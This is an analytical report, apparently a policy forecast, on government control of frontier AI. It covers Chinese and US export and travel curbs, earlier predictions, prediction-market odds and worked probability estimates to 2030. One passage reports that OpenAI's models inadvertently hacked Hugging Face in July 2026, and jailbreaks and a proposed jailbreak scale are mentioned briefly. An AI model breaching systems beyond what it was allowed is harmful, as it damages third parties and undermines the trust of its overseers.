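China began by restricting people's travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. By late September, some of their spouses and children needed it too, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), which relays a later Bloomberg report and adds that this was not a blanket ban. Rules in force since September 15 also allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that threaten industrial or technological security, as *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) explains.

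The clearest case involving ownership is Manus, which makes AI agents and moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again.

In July The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported talks between officials and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The published draft of October 16 was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it exempts foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface.

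The draft has two levels. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes an outright export ban on the core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data, and on agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Restricted technologies would need a licence. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the thresholds for a restricted model, any one of which is enough:

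- training that took at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all pass the size threshold. The open versions of Kimi and Qwen are exempt from the controls because their weights are already public, but ERNIE 5.0 is not, because it is closed. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised to license new open releases automatically, almost as soon as a company applies.

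Companies must already register certain transfers, though the government is still settling the final text. Public comment closed on November 15. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by October 22.

The US export order in June treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 over the internet as an export, whereas China's draft rules leave such use unrestricted and control the transfer of the technology. China therefore has more state control than the United States in some respects, particularly over people, but little AI has been withdrawn from the commercial market there so far.

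The centrifuge case suggests that this could change if Beijing stopped its companies from publishing new weights. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had centrifuge technology in 1960, but they agreed with Washington to keep it secret, so their work put little pressure on American controls. Without new Chinese weights, American officials could withhold a model at a lower cost to their own industry, although the weights already published would stay available.

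### Customers and revenue

Nuclear power had no customers when Congress created the monopoly, and the rules on encryption exports lasted until the market was large. Frontier AI is already far past that point. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.95 billion, up 1,127% in a year, and most of it came from customers' use of its models, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

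EconoTimes puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at about $81 billion on October 31. At that rate, 60 days without any sales would cost the company about $13 billion in revenue (81 ÷ 365 × 60). Withdrawing only the best model would cost less, because customers could fall back on older ones, as they did in June. But Anthropic has little room to absorb lost sales, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it had returned to an operating loss.

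The number of users supports the same conclusion. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people lost a product when Fable 5 went offline. In China, ByteDance's assistant Doubao had 155 million weekly users by June, according to 虎嗅网, which also reports that ChatGPT has far more worldwide.

General-purpose models are harder to take off the market than specialized ones because they have more customers. GPT-6 Cyber has few possible customers, most of them security teams that can pass a background check, so OpenAI can keep it off general sale without upsetting the public. Restrictions on such models could last for years, and hardly anyone outside the security industry would notice.

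### War

Civilian car production stopped in 1942, despite an enormous market, because the government wanted the factories, not because cars threatened anyone's security. In a mobilization, officials might likewise claim a laboratory's computing power for military work, and ordinary customers would lose access to a model even though nobody had called it dangerous.

Only mobilization on the scale of the world wars has a clear record of taking products off the commercial market. Smaller wars have had mixed effects. During the Gulf War of 1991, the Pentagon improved the civilian GPS signal because many of its own troops carried civilian receivers, but in 2001 it bought up Ikonos satellite images. An appeals court cited an active military conflict when it ruled against Anthropic in April 2026, but Claude stayed on general sale.

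### Which signs gave warning

In eleven of the sixteen cases, outsiders had less than a month's notice, and in two of those they learned of the restriction only after it had begun. The ranking below places signs higher if they came early and raised few false alarms, but most positions are based on one or two cases.

1. **A new permit or review procedure.** The centrifuge permit rule came years before private work stopped, and Executive Order 14409 came ten days before the export letter. False alarms exist: the NSA's review of academic papers never became compulsory.
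2. **A public deadline for a named company.** Hegseth's ultimatum came three days before he announced the designation, although he never used the Defense Production Act, which he had also threatened.
3. **Limits on where researchers may go.** Beijing's travel controls preceded its draft export rules by five months. They are weaker evidence than that suggests, because China has long restricted travel by people in sensitive state jobs.
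4. **Silence from a whole group of researchers.** This gave two years' warning in 1940. It would give less now, because AI companies already announce that they are withholding some methods.
5. **A bill in Congress.** The atomic energy bill became law a little over seven months after its introduction. The NSA director's plan for a cryptography law and the encryption bill of 1997 both failed.
6. **Vetted access by a company's own choice.** Project Glasswing began two months before the June order, but Google put Gemini 4 Carbon on general sale after 13 days with selected customers.
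7. **Alarm in official speech.** Officials also worried aloud about satellite imagery and supercomputers, which stayed on sale. The CIA director spoke of "digital nuclear weapons" on the day the controls on Fable 5 ended.
8. **Government shareholdings and the hiring of former intelligence officers.** Both are now common, and neither has led to a withdrawal.

Sudden outages, export letters and government-approved customer lists don't belong in this ranking because they appear at the same time as the restriction, but they help forecast what comes next. After June 12, observers knew that the Commerce Department was willing to use export law against a model, so the request to OpenAI two weeks later was much less surprising.

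## Published forecasts of state control and how they have fared

Several writers predicted state control of AI before 2026. Those who gave dates expected the US government to act through contracts, mergers or takeovers, and none described an export letter that would stop a company selling its best model. The article that came closest to describing the events of June 2026 gave no dates. Forecasting sites have also estimated the probability of state control, but most of their questions are about nationalization, which has not happened.

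### Aschenbrenner's government project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He argued that no start-up could stop Chinese spies from stealing its model weights, and that officials would not leave a decisive weapon to a company's chief executive. He expected officials to act late and then suddenly, as they did over Covid in March 2020.

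| Aschenbrenner's terms | Due | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "the mood in Washington will become somber" | About 2026 or 2027 | Met |
| "some form of government AGI project" | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |
| The leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge | With the project | Not yet due; they remain rivals |
| Congress "will appropriate trillions for chips and power" | With the project | Not yet due; no sign of it |
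| The core research team "will move to a secure location" | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet due; the NSA reportedly wanted a small team, but only for cryptography |
| "a coalition of democracies" | With the project | Not yet due; officials reportedly wanted new models kept from British testers |

A few alarmed speeches would be enough to fulfil the prediction about Washington's mood. The predictions of a merger, trillions of dollars in spending and a secure site are specific enough to be proved wrong. The prediction of a government project is much vaguer, because Aschenbrenner wrote that it need not be literal nationalization and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In 2028 he could therefore count a large defence contract with one laboratory as a success.

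Dubach scored the essay's predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* on May 21, 2026. Most of the technical predictions had come true or were on track, while most of the political ones were unfulfilled or had gone the other way. Dubach noted that export controls had loosened. Three weeks later the Commerce Department used export law to shut down two models, which shows that an interim verdict on politics can quickly become outdated. But in December the three most specific political predictions looked no closer to coming true.

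Aschenbrenner also expected companies to sell civilian versions only after the most dangerous period had passed. He was writing about superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, so the public sale of today's models does not contradict his forecast.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described the near future month by month through an invented company, OpenBrain, which leads the field. The scenario follows a single path and gives no probability for each step. They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI but that their median estimates were somewhat later, and in July 2025 they moved one of their main technical forecasts back by a year and a half. If some of the 2027 steps come late, that will therefore be only weak evidence against their view.

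| Step in the scenario | Date | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing starts the "nationalization of Chinese AI research" | Mid-2026 | Missed, on public evidence; controls tightened, but the companies still compete |
| The Pentagon "quietly but significantly" expands its contracts with OpenBrain | Late 2026 | Partly met |
| OpenBrain "elects not to release" its new model | January 2027 | Partly met, nine months early, by Claude Mythos Preview |
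| The President considers nationalization but only adds "security requirements" to a contract | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| The contract requires clearances for "anyone working on OpenBrain's models" | May 2027 | Not yet due; reportedly under discussion for cryptography |
| Britain's AI testers do not see the newest models | May 2027 | Partly met early, if the reports of September 2026 are right |
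| Officials plan to use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres | August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Officials and executives run OpenBrain through a joint "Oversight Committee" | October 2027 | Not yet due |

The evidence on Pentagon contracts is mixed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and related command systems in fiscal 2027, including $46 billion for computing and the use of frontier models. This request does not establish that contracts will follow, and the same article reports a claim that the Pentagon's business with Anthropic might fall to zero by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined a leading company that was careful to stay on good terms with the government, but did not foresee the Pentagon pushing out a leading developer.

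In the scenario, officials increase their control mainly through OpenBrain's defence contract, and export controls apply to chips. In reality, officials restricted sales to the public first and had not required clearances by December. They acted about a year before the comparable steps in the scenario, using a power the scenario does not mention.

AI 2027 was more accurate about what the public could buy. In the scenario, OpenBrain releases a cheaper, weaker version of its best model in July 2027 and keeps the full one for itself. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos is similar, except that approved customers can use Mythos. No official in the main scenario orders a model off the market, so state control and withdrawal are separate there, as they have been in the record so far.

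### Control by many partial measures

In *Soft Nationalization*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke (2024) argued that a new Manhattan Project was unlikely. They expected "progressively increasing government control over frontier AI labs via iterative policy levers", with full nationalization only as a last resort. They listed thirteen sets of measures, from monitoring to outright purchase. The set covering customers includes contract approvals similar to arms-export licences, and lists of who may or may not use a model. These customer measures describe well what happened in June 2026, almost two years after the paper was written.

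Their main prediction has come true. By December officials had used contracts and binding limits on customers, and had asked for and obtained early testing and a pause in some research. Officials had discussed clearances and shareholdings but gone no further. But the list of predicted measures is so long that almost any intervention would have confirmed the theory, and because the forecast gave no dates or probabilities, it could hardly have failed by now.

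One of Cheng and Katzke's more specific claims did worse. They wrote that, without an international agreement, the government "by default" would "avoid actions that inhibit American R&D in AI". The reported pause in cryptography research contradicts this, though only in one field.

In a comment on the article, a reader called Akash argued that the legal and economic obstacles to nationalization would matter little if the government became frightened enough of superintelligence. The reply was that owning a laboratory differs from controlling it, and that officials mostly want control over particular uses. The events of 2026 support the reply, since Commerce stopped a sale within hours without owning any shares. They do not test Akash's argument, because officials have not yet shown that much fear.

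### The sceptics

No well-known forecast seems to have predicted that commercial pressure would keep the best models on sale until a specific date. Sceptics mostly disputed other claims. For example, Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, doubted that AGI would arrive by 2027, which is a reason to expect state control later rather than never.

The best statement of the case that private companies will lead AI development comes from an expert workshop. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts who would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the United States does so by 2035. Those who doubted that the government would lead cited its preference for private enterprise, its lack of expertise and tight budgets. They also thought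 progress might be too fast for officials to respond.

Up to December 2026, the sceptics were right that development would stay in private hands. The worry that officials would be slow to act looks weaker after June, when the Commerce Department acted within days of a model's release, although stopping a sale is much easier than organizing a project to build a model.

On average the participants gave a government-led project a 34% chance, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%. The total consists of five routes:

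- a consortium of laboratories led by the government: 14%
- a single private contractor: 9%
- a government laboratory: 4%
- nationalization of a company partway through the work: 4%
- legal compulsion of a company: 3%

The participants had also seen data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 23% of past AI developments, 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and 78% of megaprojects. As with patents, the base rate can more than triple depending on the comparison set. Three hours of discussion hardly changed anyone's estimate.

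### Probabilities on forecasting sites

Metaculus collects predictions without betting, Manifold uses play money, and Polymarket uses real money. Market prices are usually read as probabilities, so 49 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens means a chance of about 49%. The longest-running questions concern nationalization. They include Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* and Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*.

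| Question | Test | Probability | Date and number of forecasters | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: will a nationalized organization develop the first AGI? | Full nationalization | 12% | December 2024; 69 | Open |
| Manifold: control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | "Dominant" control, as the question's author judges it | 37% | November 2024; 67 | Open |
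| Manifold: any frontier company nationalized by January 2030, "soft" version | Two of three kinds of control | 78% | September 2025; 9 | Open |
| The same, "hard" version | Majority ownership or comprehensive control | 47% | September 2025; 9 | Open |
| Manifold: a major AI organization nationalized before 2029 | "Ownership or control", undefined | 23% | September 2025; 9 | Open |
| Manifold: a federal stake of at least 5% in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta or xAI by 2026 | Direct ownership; complex cases left open | 10% | December 2025; 7 | No deal announced |
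| Manifold: export directives on more US models by the end of 2026 | A new binding action, even if later withdrawn | 52% | June 17, 2026; 23 | No public case known |

The smallest markets deserve little weight because a few play-money bets can change their probabilities substantially. In September 2025, nine traders on one question put "hard" nationalization by January 2030 at 47%, while nine traders on another put nationalization before 2029 at 23%. One extra year can hardly double the probability, especially as the 47% question has the stricter test.

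### Partial control that does not count

Questions that require full nationalization would resolve "no" even if officials chose every customer of every new model. Workshop participants gave a government-led project a 34% probability, but nationalization made up only 4 of those percentage points, so a question about nationalization alone would have missed nearly 90% of the total.

Even the workshop's broader definition requires the government both to decide when development starts and stops and to acquire the finished model. It would exclude a case in which a President could halt any training run but never did. It would also exclude the June export order, which stopped sales but left development to Anthropic.

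Manifold's "soft" test was meant to cover partial control, but the June restrictions on Anthropic would probably not have met it either. The test requires measures from at least two of three groups (management, operations and finance). Government approval of "any foreign customer" counts under operations, and Anthropic needed a licence to offer its two best models to any foreigner. But officials had no seats on its board, no veto over its executives and no special shares, so the measures fell into only one group.

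A carefully worded question can also miss the kind of event it was written to forecast. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) was meant to find out whether "something like this" would happen again that year. It did, nine days after the market stood at 52%, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers. But OpenAI was responding to a request, and only binding actions count. One trader had estimated the chance at 70%, partly because the criteria seemed to cast "a wide net".

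### Wording that lets almost anything count

Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* asks whether the government will assume "ownership or control" of a major laboratory but does not define control, so someone could argue that officials controlled Anthropic for 18 days in June. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* lists a related question, at 32% in January 2025, on whether OpenAI would be nationalized or "have the Defense Production Act applied to it" by mid-2030. A requirement to report safety tests would satisfy the literal wording, and President Biden had used the act to impose one in 2023.

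Another Manifold question depends on whether leading news networks or the government use the word "nationalization", so the choice of word could matter more than what officials do. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the term "can obscure as much as it clarifies". The Manifold question also excludes a relationship like a military contractor's, which Aschenbrenner would count as a government project, so one large contract could fulfill his forecast and still leave the question at "no".

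How questions on shareholdings resolve also depends on the details of their rules. Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* would not count a government that merely invested in a fund holding the shares, yet OpenAI proposed that a public fund should hold its donated shares. Polymarket's rules for stakes in other companies, reproduced in Struct's *Will the US federal government take a stake in Pfizer Inc*, do count a fund that the government wholly owns or controls. According to Struct's *Will the US federal government take a stake in Samsung Electronics*, they also count binding agreements but not plans or suggestions. Under those rules, OpenAI's offer would count only once it became a signed deal.

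### Prices around June 12, 2026

The best long-run comparison comes from Manifold's question on whether a top US laboratory will be nationalized by 2030, which stood at 42% in January 2025. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* shows 65%, from 39 forecasters, about a week after the June order. The readings are 17 months apart, so they cannot show how much of the rise came from the order. Manifold's chart for the question on control of OpenAI marks a 15-point jump when Aschenbrenner published his essay. His argument may have moved traders, but it was not new evidence of what officials would do.

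The order also prompted bets on when Fable would return. On June 16, Polymarket traders gave the government a 49% chance of lifting its ban on foreign use by June 30, according to CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026). By about June 24, traders had correctly come to expect a short ban. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026) records prices implying a 65% chance of a return to American customers by July 1 and a 91% chance by July 31.

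A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25:

- Ban lifted by June 30, at 49%: (1 − 0.49)² ≈ 0.26
- Fable back by July 1, at 65%: (1 − 0.65)² ≈ 0.12

The later forecast was better, but traders had eight more days of news, and both bets concern the same settlement. The two results are weak evidence of how well the same sites can forecast nationalization in 2030.

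Small differences in wording mattered here too. Manifold traders put the chance of Europeans getting Fable back "before July 1" at 51%, almost the same as Polymarket's price for an end to the ban by June 30. The government lifted the ban on June 30, but customers got Fable back on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Read literally, the Polymarket question resolves "yes" and the Manifold question resolves "no".

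### Questions that nobody seems to have asked

No public forecasting question appears to be devoted to security clearances for AI researchers, though Manifold's "soft" test includes them as one of many conditions. None seems to cover whether a company's best model will stay off general sale for a stated number of days. Kalshi, a real-money exchange, has listed a question on state bans on new data centres, but apparently none on federal control of AI laboratories.

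A useful forecasting question on state control would count documented government requests as well as orders. A question on withdrawal from the market would need a rule for cases like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic chose to hold back until it had a filtered model of the same class to sell.

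## A worked estimate of probabilities to 2030

The table lists five events that would each be a large step towards state control of frontier AI or its withdrawal from the market. Each is phrased as a question that outsiders could settle, with deadlines at the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. "Leading company" means Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI.

| Question | Resolves "yes" if, before the deadline | What does not count |
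|---|---|---|
| Sales order | A binding federal order makes a leading company stop selling one of its two most capable models to Americans for at least seven days in a row, after general sale has begun | Requests; halts before release; halts that affect only foreigners |
| Clearance rule | A leading company lets only people with security clearances do some research that it pays for itself and does for no government customer | Clearances for staff who serve government customers |
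| Federal shares | The federal government, or a fund it controls, receives shares in a leading company or its parent under an agreement with the company | Offers and unsigned plans; shares in federal employees' retirement funds |
| Classified weights | Officials classify the weights of a model that a leading company made for sale | Copies on classified networks; versions trained further on secret data |
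| Year-long halt | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each keep their newest announced general model off general sale for the same 365 days, and sell nothing else as capable | Halts during which a filtered version, such as Fable 5, is on sale |

Proof could be a published order, a company statement, a court or securities filing, or reports from two news organizations with separate sources. Retirement funds must be excluded because the federal employees' plan already holds shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, through an index fund.

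The June 2026 order against Anthropic would have met the test for a sales order. The limits on GPT-5.6 would not have, because OpenAI had not yet put the model on sale and officials requested the limits rather than ordering them. Fortune (2026) still counted them as the second time in a month that a leading laboratory's best model had been held back. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance to launch the model, telling reporters that "no such permission is required or granted". A question that counted requests would measure state control better, but disputes like this one would make it harder to settle.

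### A base rate from one order

Commercial frontier models have been on sale for about four years, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In that time the government is known to have ordered released models off the market once. (One letter covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so they count as one event.)

The textbook way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show that its answer depends on the unit of time. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, the rule gives a 33% chance of one in the next ten years to a forecaster who counts in decades, and 48% to one who counts in years. A method that treats time as continuous avoids this problem:

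1. Assume that orders arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate that nobody knows.
2. Start with a weak prior, an opinion about the rate that a little evidence can easily change. The one used here has the same effect as having already seen half an event.
3. Update the prior on the record of *a* events in *T* years.
4. For every possible rate, work out the chance of no event in the next *t* years, then average these chances, giving more weight to the rates that fit the record better.

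The chance of at least one more event within *t* years is then 1 − (T/(T+t))^(a+0.5). If there has been one order in four years, the chance of another within a year is 1 − (4/5)^1.5, or about 28%. Sevilla and Erdil use an exponent of either *a* or *a* + 1, depending on how the forecaster chose the period. Those exponents would give 20% and 36%, respectively.

The choice of period matters much more than the choice of exponent:

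| Start of the record | Length in years | Chance of another order within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 | 28% |
| Trump's return to office, January 2025 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 0.67 | 75% |
| The order itself, June 2026 | 0.5 | 81% |

Every row contains the same single order, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the starting date the forecaster picks. The formula's average rate is 1.5 divided by the number of years in the record, which gives 0.375 orders a year for the longest record and 3 a year for the shortest.

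The six-month record is biased because it starts with the order, so it would contain at least one event however rare such events are. Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving out the first event in these cases, which lowers the 81% to 42%. They also warn that their method gives poor guidance when the record is short and there are other reasons to expect a long wait.

Starting in April 2026 is easier to defend, because officials had little reason to order a model off the market before one could find and exploit software flaws as well as Mythos Preview did. But April looks like a turning point partly because of what happened in June, so this choice also relies on hindsight. The four-year record has the opposite fault, because it includes years when hardly anyone in government was alarmed. It is still the best starting point if the forecaster then adjusts openly for the stronger models. The four-year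 record gives a 30% chance of another order taking a model off the market by the end of 2027, almost thirteen months away, and a 65% chance by the end of 2030.

### Updating on related signs

No AI company is known to have had a clearance rule for its own research, so a forecaster has to start from a guess. Suppose that before the news of December 2026 she put the chance that one would exist by the end of 2027 at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She then reads that the NSA has sent companies a proposal for such a rule. If she gives this news a likelihood ratio of 4, her odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%.

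She also reads that three companies paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. If this were her only evidence, she would give it a ratio of 3. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 12 to 19, or 39%, but that would be right only if the two signs were independent. The proposal and the pauses belong to the same NSA effort, and the same two anonymous sources described both in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, so the pauses add little once she knows about the proposal. If she gives them a ratio of only 1.3, the odds are 5.2 to 19, or about 22%.

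The 5% and all three ratios are judgements, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. With the same two signs, a forecaster who started at 2% would end at 10%, and one who started at 10% would end at 37%.

### Estimates for the five questions

The estimates below are also judgements. The figures in brackets are the range within which a careful person could disagree.

| Question | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 |
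|---|---|---|
| Sales order | 20% (10–35%) | 50% (30–70%) |
| Clearance rule | 22% (10–37%) | 40% (20–60%) |
| Federal shares | 25% (12–40%) | 40% (25–60%) |
| Classified weights | 2% (0.5–5%) | 8% (2–18%) |
| Year-long halt | Under 0.5% | 3% (1–8%) |

Narrower ranges would be hard to defend, given the average interval of 11% to 61% in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*.

The estimate for a sales order starts from the base rates of 30% and 65%. Officials need an order only when a company refuses to cooperate. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, officials first tried to get Anthropic to pause Fable 5 and sent the export letter when that failed, though Anthropic says nobody told it why it should pause. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 on request. Halving the odds seems reasonable because companies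 now have more reason to agree and officials can raise objections before a model goes on sale.

The next export order might also stop sales only to foreigners, if the company can check its users' nationality by then. That justifies multiplying the odds by 0.8.

However, models are getting stronger, and the government has set no clear standard for developers to meet. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the June talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. A later model could lack such alignment in many ways. Multiplying by 1.5 for these reasons gives a combined factor of 0.6 and estimates of 20% and 53%, the second of which the table rounds to 50%.

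For a clearance rule, the 22% comes from the calculation above. If the chance of a rule were the same every year, the initial 5% for 2027 would grow to 18% by the end of 2030. News from December 2026 is weaker evidence about 2029 than about 2027, so the ratio for the two signs together should be about 3 instead of 5.2, which raises the 18% to 39%. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. If he is right, a rule might not last, but even a short-lived one would count as a "yes".

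For federal shareholdings, it is better to count deals than years. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 30 federal stakes in about 18 months, none of them in a leading AI company. At that pace, the government would make about 21 more deals by the end of 2027 and 81 by the end of 2030. Using deals instead of years in the formula gives a 1 − (30/51)^0.5, or 23%, chance of a federal stake in a leading AI company by the end of 2027, and a 48% chance by the end of 2030.

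Other evidence on shares is mixed. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that the President named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible targets. *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) describes OpenAI's offer as a way to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over who shares the profits. That pressure remains, but five months after the offer was reported, nobody had announced a deal. A stock-market listing could make one harder, partly because OpenAI would have to explain to public shareholders why it was giving away 5% of the company. The 2027 estimate is therefore close to the base rate. The 2030 estimate is below it because the recent pace of deals reflects one president's preferences, and his term ends in January 2029.

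No known cases of classified weights in four years would give an 11% chance of one by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2030. Sevilla and Erdil's warning applies here, because the ownership test for classification is a good reason to expect a long wait, so it helps to use a longer record. Leaving patents aside, officials are known to have treated privately developed technology as secret in at least two cases since 1946, KMS Fusion and SILEX. Two cases in 80 years give 3% and 12% for the same dates. Both cases relied on nuclear law, which has no equivalent for AI, but few technologies in those 80 years have worried officials as much as AI does now, so a modest reduction to 2% and 8% seems right.

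A year-long halt could meet the 2027 deadline only if it began by January 1, 2027, and all three companies were still selling new general models in early December 2026. To meet the 2030 deadline, it would have to begin by January 1, 2030. One estimate of that chance uses the historical record since the Navy took over radio in April 1917. The takeover itself isn't counted because it marks the start of the record. The only comparable halt in the almost 110 years since is the wartime stop to civilian car production, which gives a 4% chance that another begins within three years. This figure covers all industries, so it is probably too high for AI unless AI is unusually exposed.

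The other way to estimate the chance of a halt is to multiply the probabilities for each company. Suppose there is a 15% chance that one of the three companies keeps its newest general model off sale for a year, a 40% chance that a second then does the same, and a 50% chance that the third follows. The chance that all three do so is 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 3%. If each company had a 6% chance and decided independently, it would be only 0.02%. The higher figure is more realistic because a single law, war or frightening discovery could stop all three.

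Money is the main reason to keep the estimate low. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies preparing what could be record stock-market listings. In early September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, but it still planned to sell the model broadly and reserve only the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. A company that can restrict a model's most dangerous abilities this way has little reason to stop selling the rest.

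Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) provides an outside check. Its 82 forecasters give a 20% chance of this happening before 2029. Taking control of a company would be a bigger step than a sales order or a clearance rule, so it makes sense that both have higher estimates for 2030.

### A new president, a major attack and secret action

The next presidential term begins on January 20, 2029, too late to affect the 2027 estimates, but it covers almost half the time from now to the end of 2030. The table shows the 2030 estimates if the next administration is half or twice as likely as this one to bring about each event in a given month. It also shows the estimates if a major AI attack happens in 2027, and how often the public would learn of each event by the deadline.

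| Question | Estimate for 2030 | Next president half as active | Next president twice as active | After a major attack in 2027 | Share of cases public by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales order | 50% | 42% | 63% | 80% | Nearly all |
| Clearance rule | 40% | 35% | 49% | 55% | 70% |
| Federal shares | 40% | 36% | 48% | 42% | Nearly all |
| Classified weights | 8% | 6% | 12% | 15% | 40% |
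| Year-long halt | 3% | 2.5% | 4% | 8% | Nearly all |

A new president in 2029 would change most of these estimates less than one might expect, because much of the risk comes before then. A change of party might not lower the chance that the federal government takes shares in AI companies, since Senator Bernie Sanders wants it to have a far larger stake than OpenAI has offered.

A major attack, such as one in which an AI model shuts down a power grid or a large bank for several days, would matter more. The 20% estimate for a sales order by the end of 2027 already includes this possibility. If there is a 10% chance of such an attack by then, a 60% chance of an order after it and a 16% chance of an order otherwise, the total is 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 16%, or about 20%.

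Smaller incidents deserve much less weight. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this and other breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs, and that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner. No order against a released model is known to have followed. In an August letter on cyber defence, technology companies and others said they expected AI attacks to become more frequent and more complicated in the following months. Raising the estimate sharply after each attack would soon make it far too high.

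Some of the events in the five questions would be much harder to keep secret than others. Customers would notice an order to stop sales within minutes, and a listed company has to tell its shareholders about a large new investor. A clearance rule is easier to hide. The press reported Anthropic's pause in cryptography research about two months after it began in October 2026.

A two-month delay would hide anything that happened in the last two months before a deadline. Those months are about 16% of the time left until the end of 2027, but only 4% of the time left until the end of 2030. Some rules would stay hidden for much longer because cleared staff aren't allowed to discuss their work. If the public learned of 60% of clearance rules by the end of 2027, the 22% chance of a rule would give a 13% chance (0.6 × 22%) that the question resolves "yes".

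A lack of reports is therefore only partly reassuring, as it is for secretly rejected models. If no clearance rule has been reported by the end of 2027, the likelihood ratio is 0.4, and the chance that a rule exists anyway falls from 22% to 10%. For classified weights, a lack of reports through the end of 2030 would lower the estimate only from 8% to 5%.

### Signs that should change the estimates

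The likelihood ratios in the table below are judgements, and each applies to its sign taken alone. A ratio below 1 lowers the estimate. When two signs come from the same dispute, as the NSA's proposal and the pauses do, the forecaster should apply the stronger sign's ratio in full and move the other's much closer to 1.

In June Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreaks that would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it and how easily others could find it. The jailbreak Amazon found would probably have scored low on the first two. If officials adopted the scale, they would find it harder to justify an order over a similar finding.

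The new estimates are for the end of 2027, except those for a year-long halt, which are for the end of 2030.

| Question and current estimate | Sign | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales order, 20% | A major AI attack | 6 | 60% |
| | Officials ask a company to withdraw a released model, and it publicly refuses | 5 | 56% |
| | The Commerce Department publishes a licence rule for models above a technical threshold | 2 | 33% |
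| | A senior official calls AI a weapon | 1.1 | 22% |
| | Officials adopt a common scale for jailbreaks | 0.8 | 17% |
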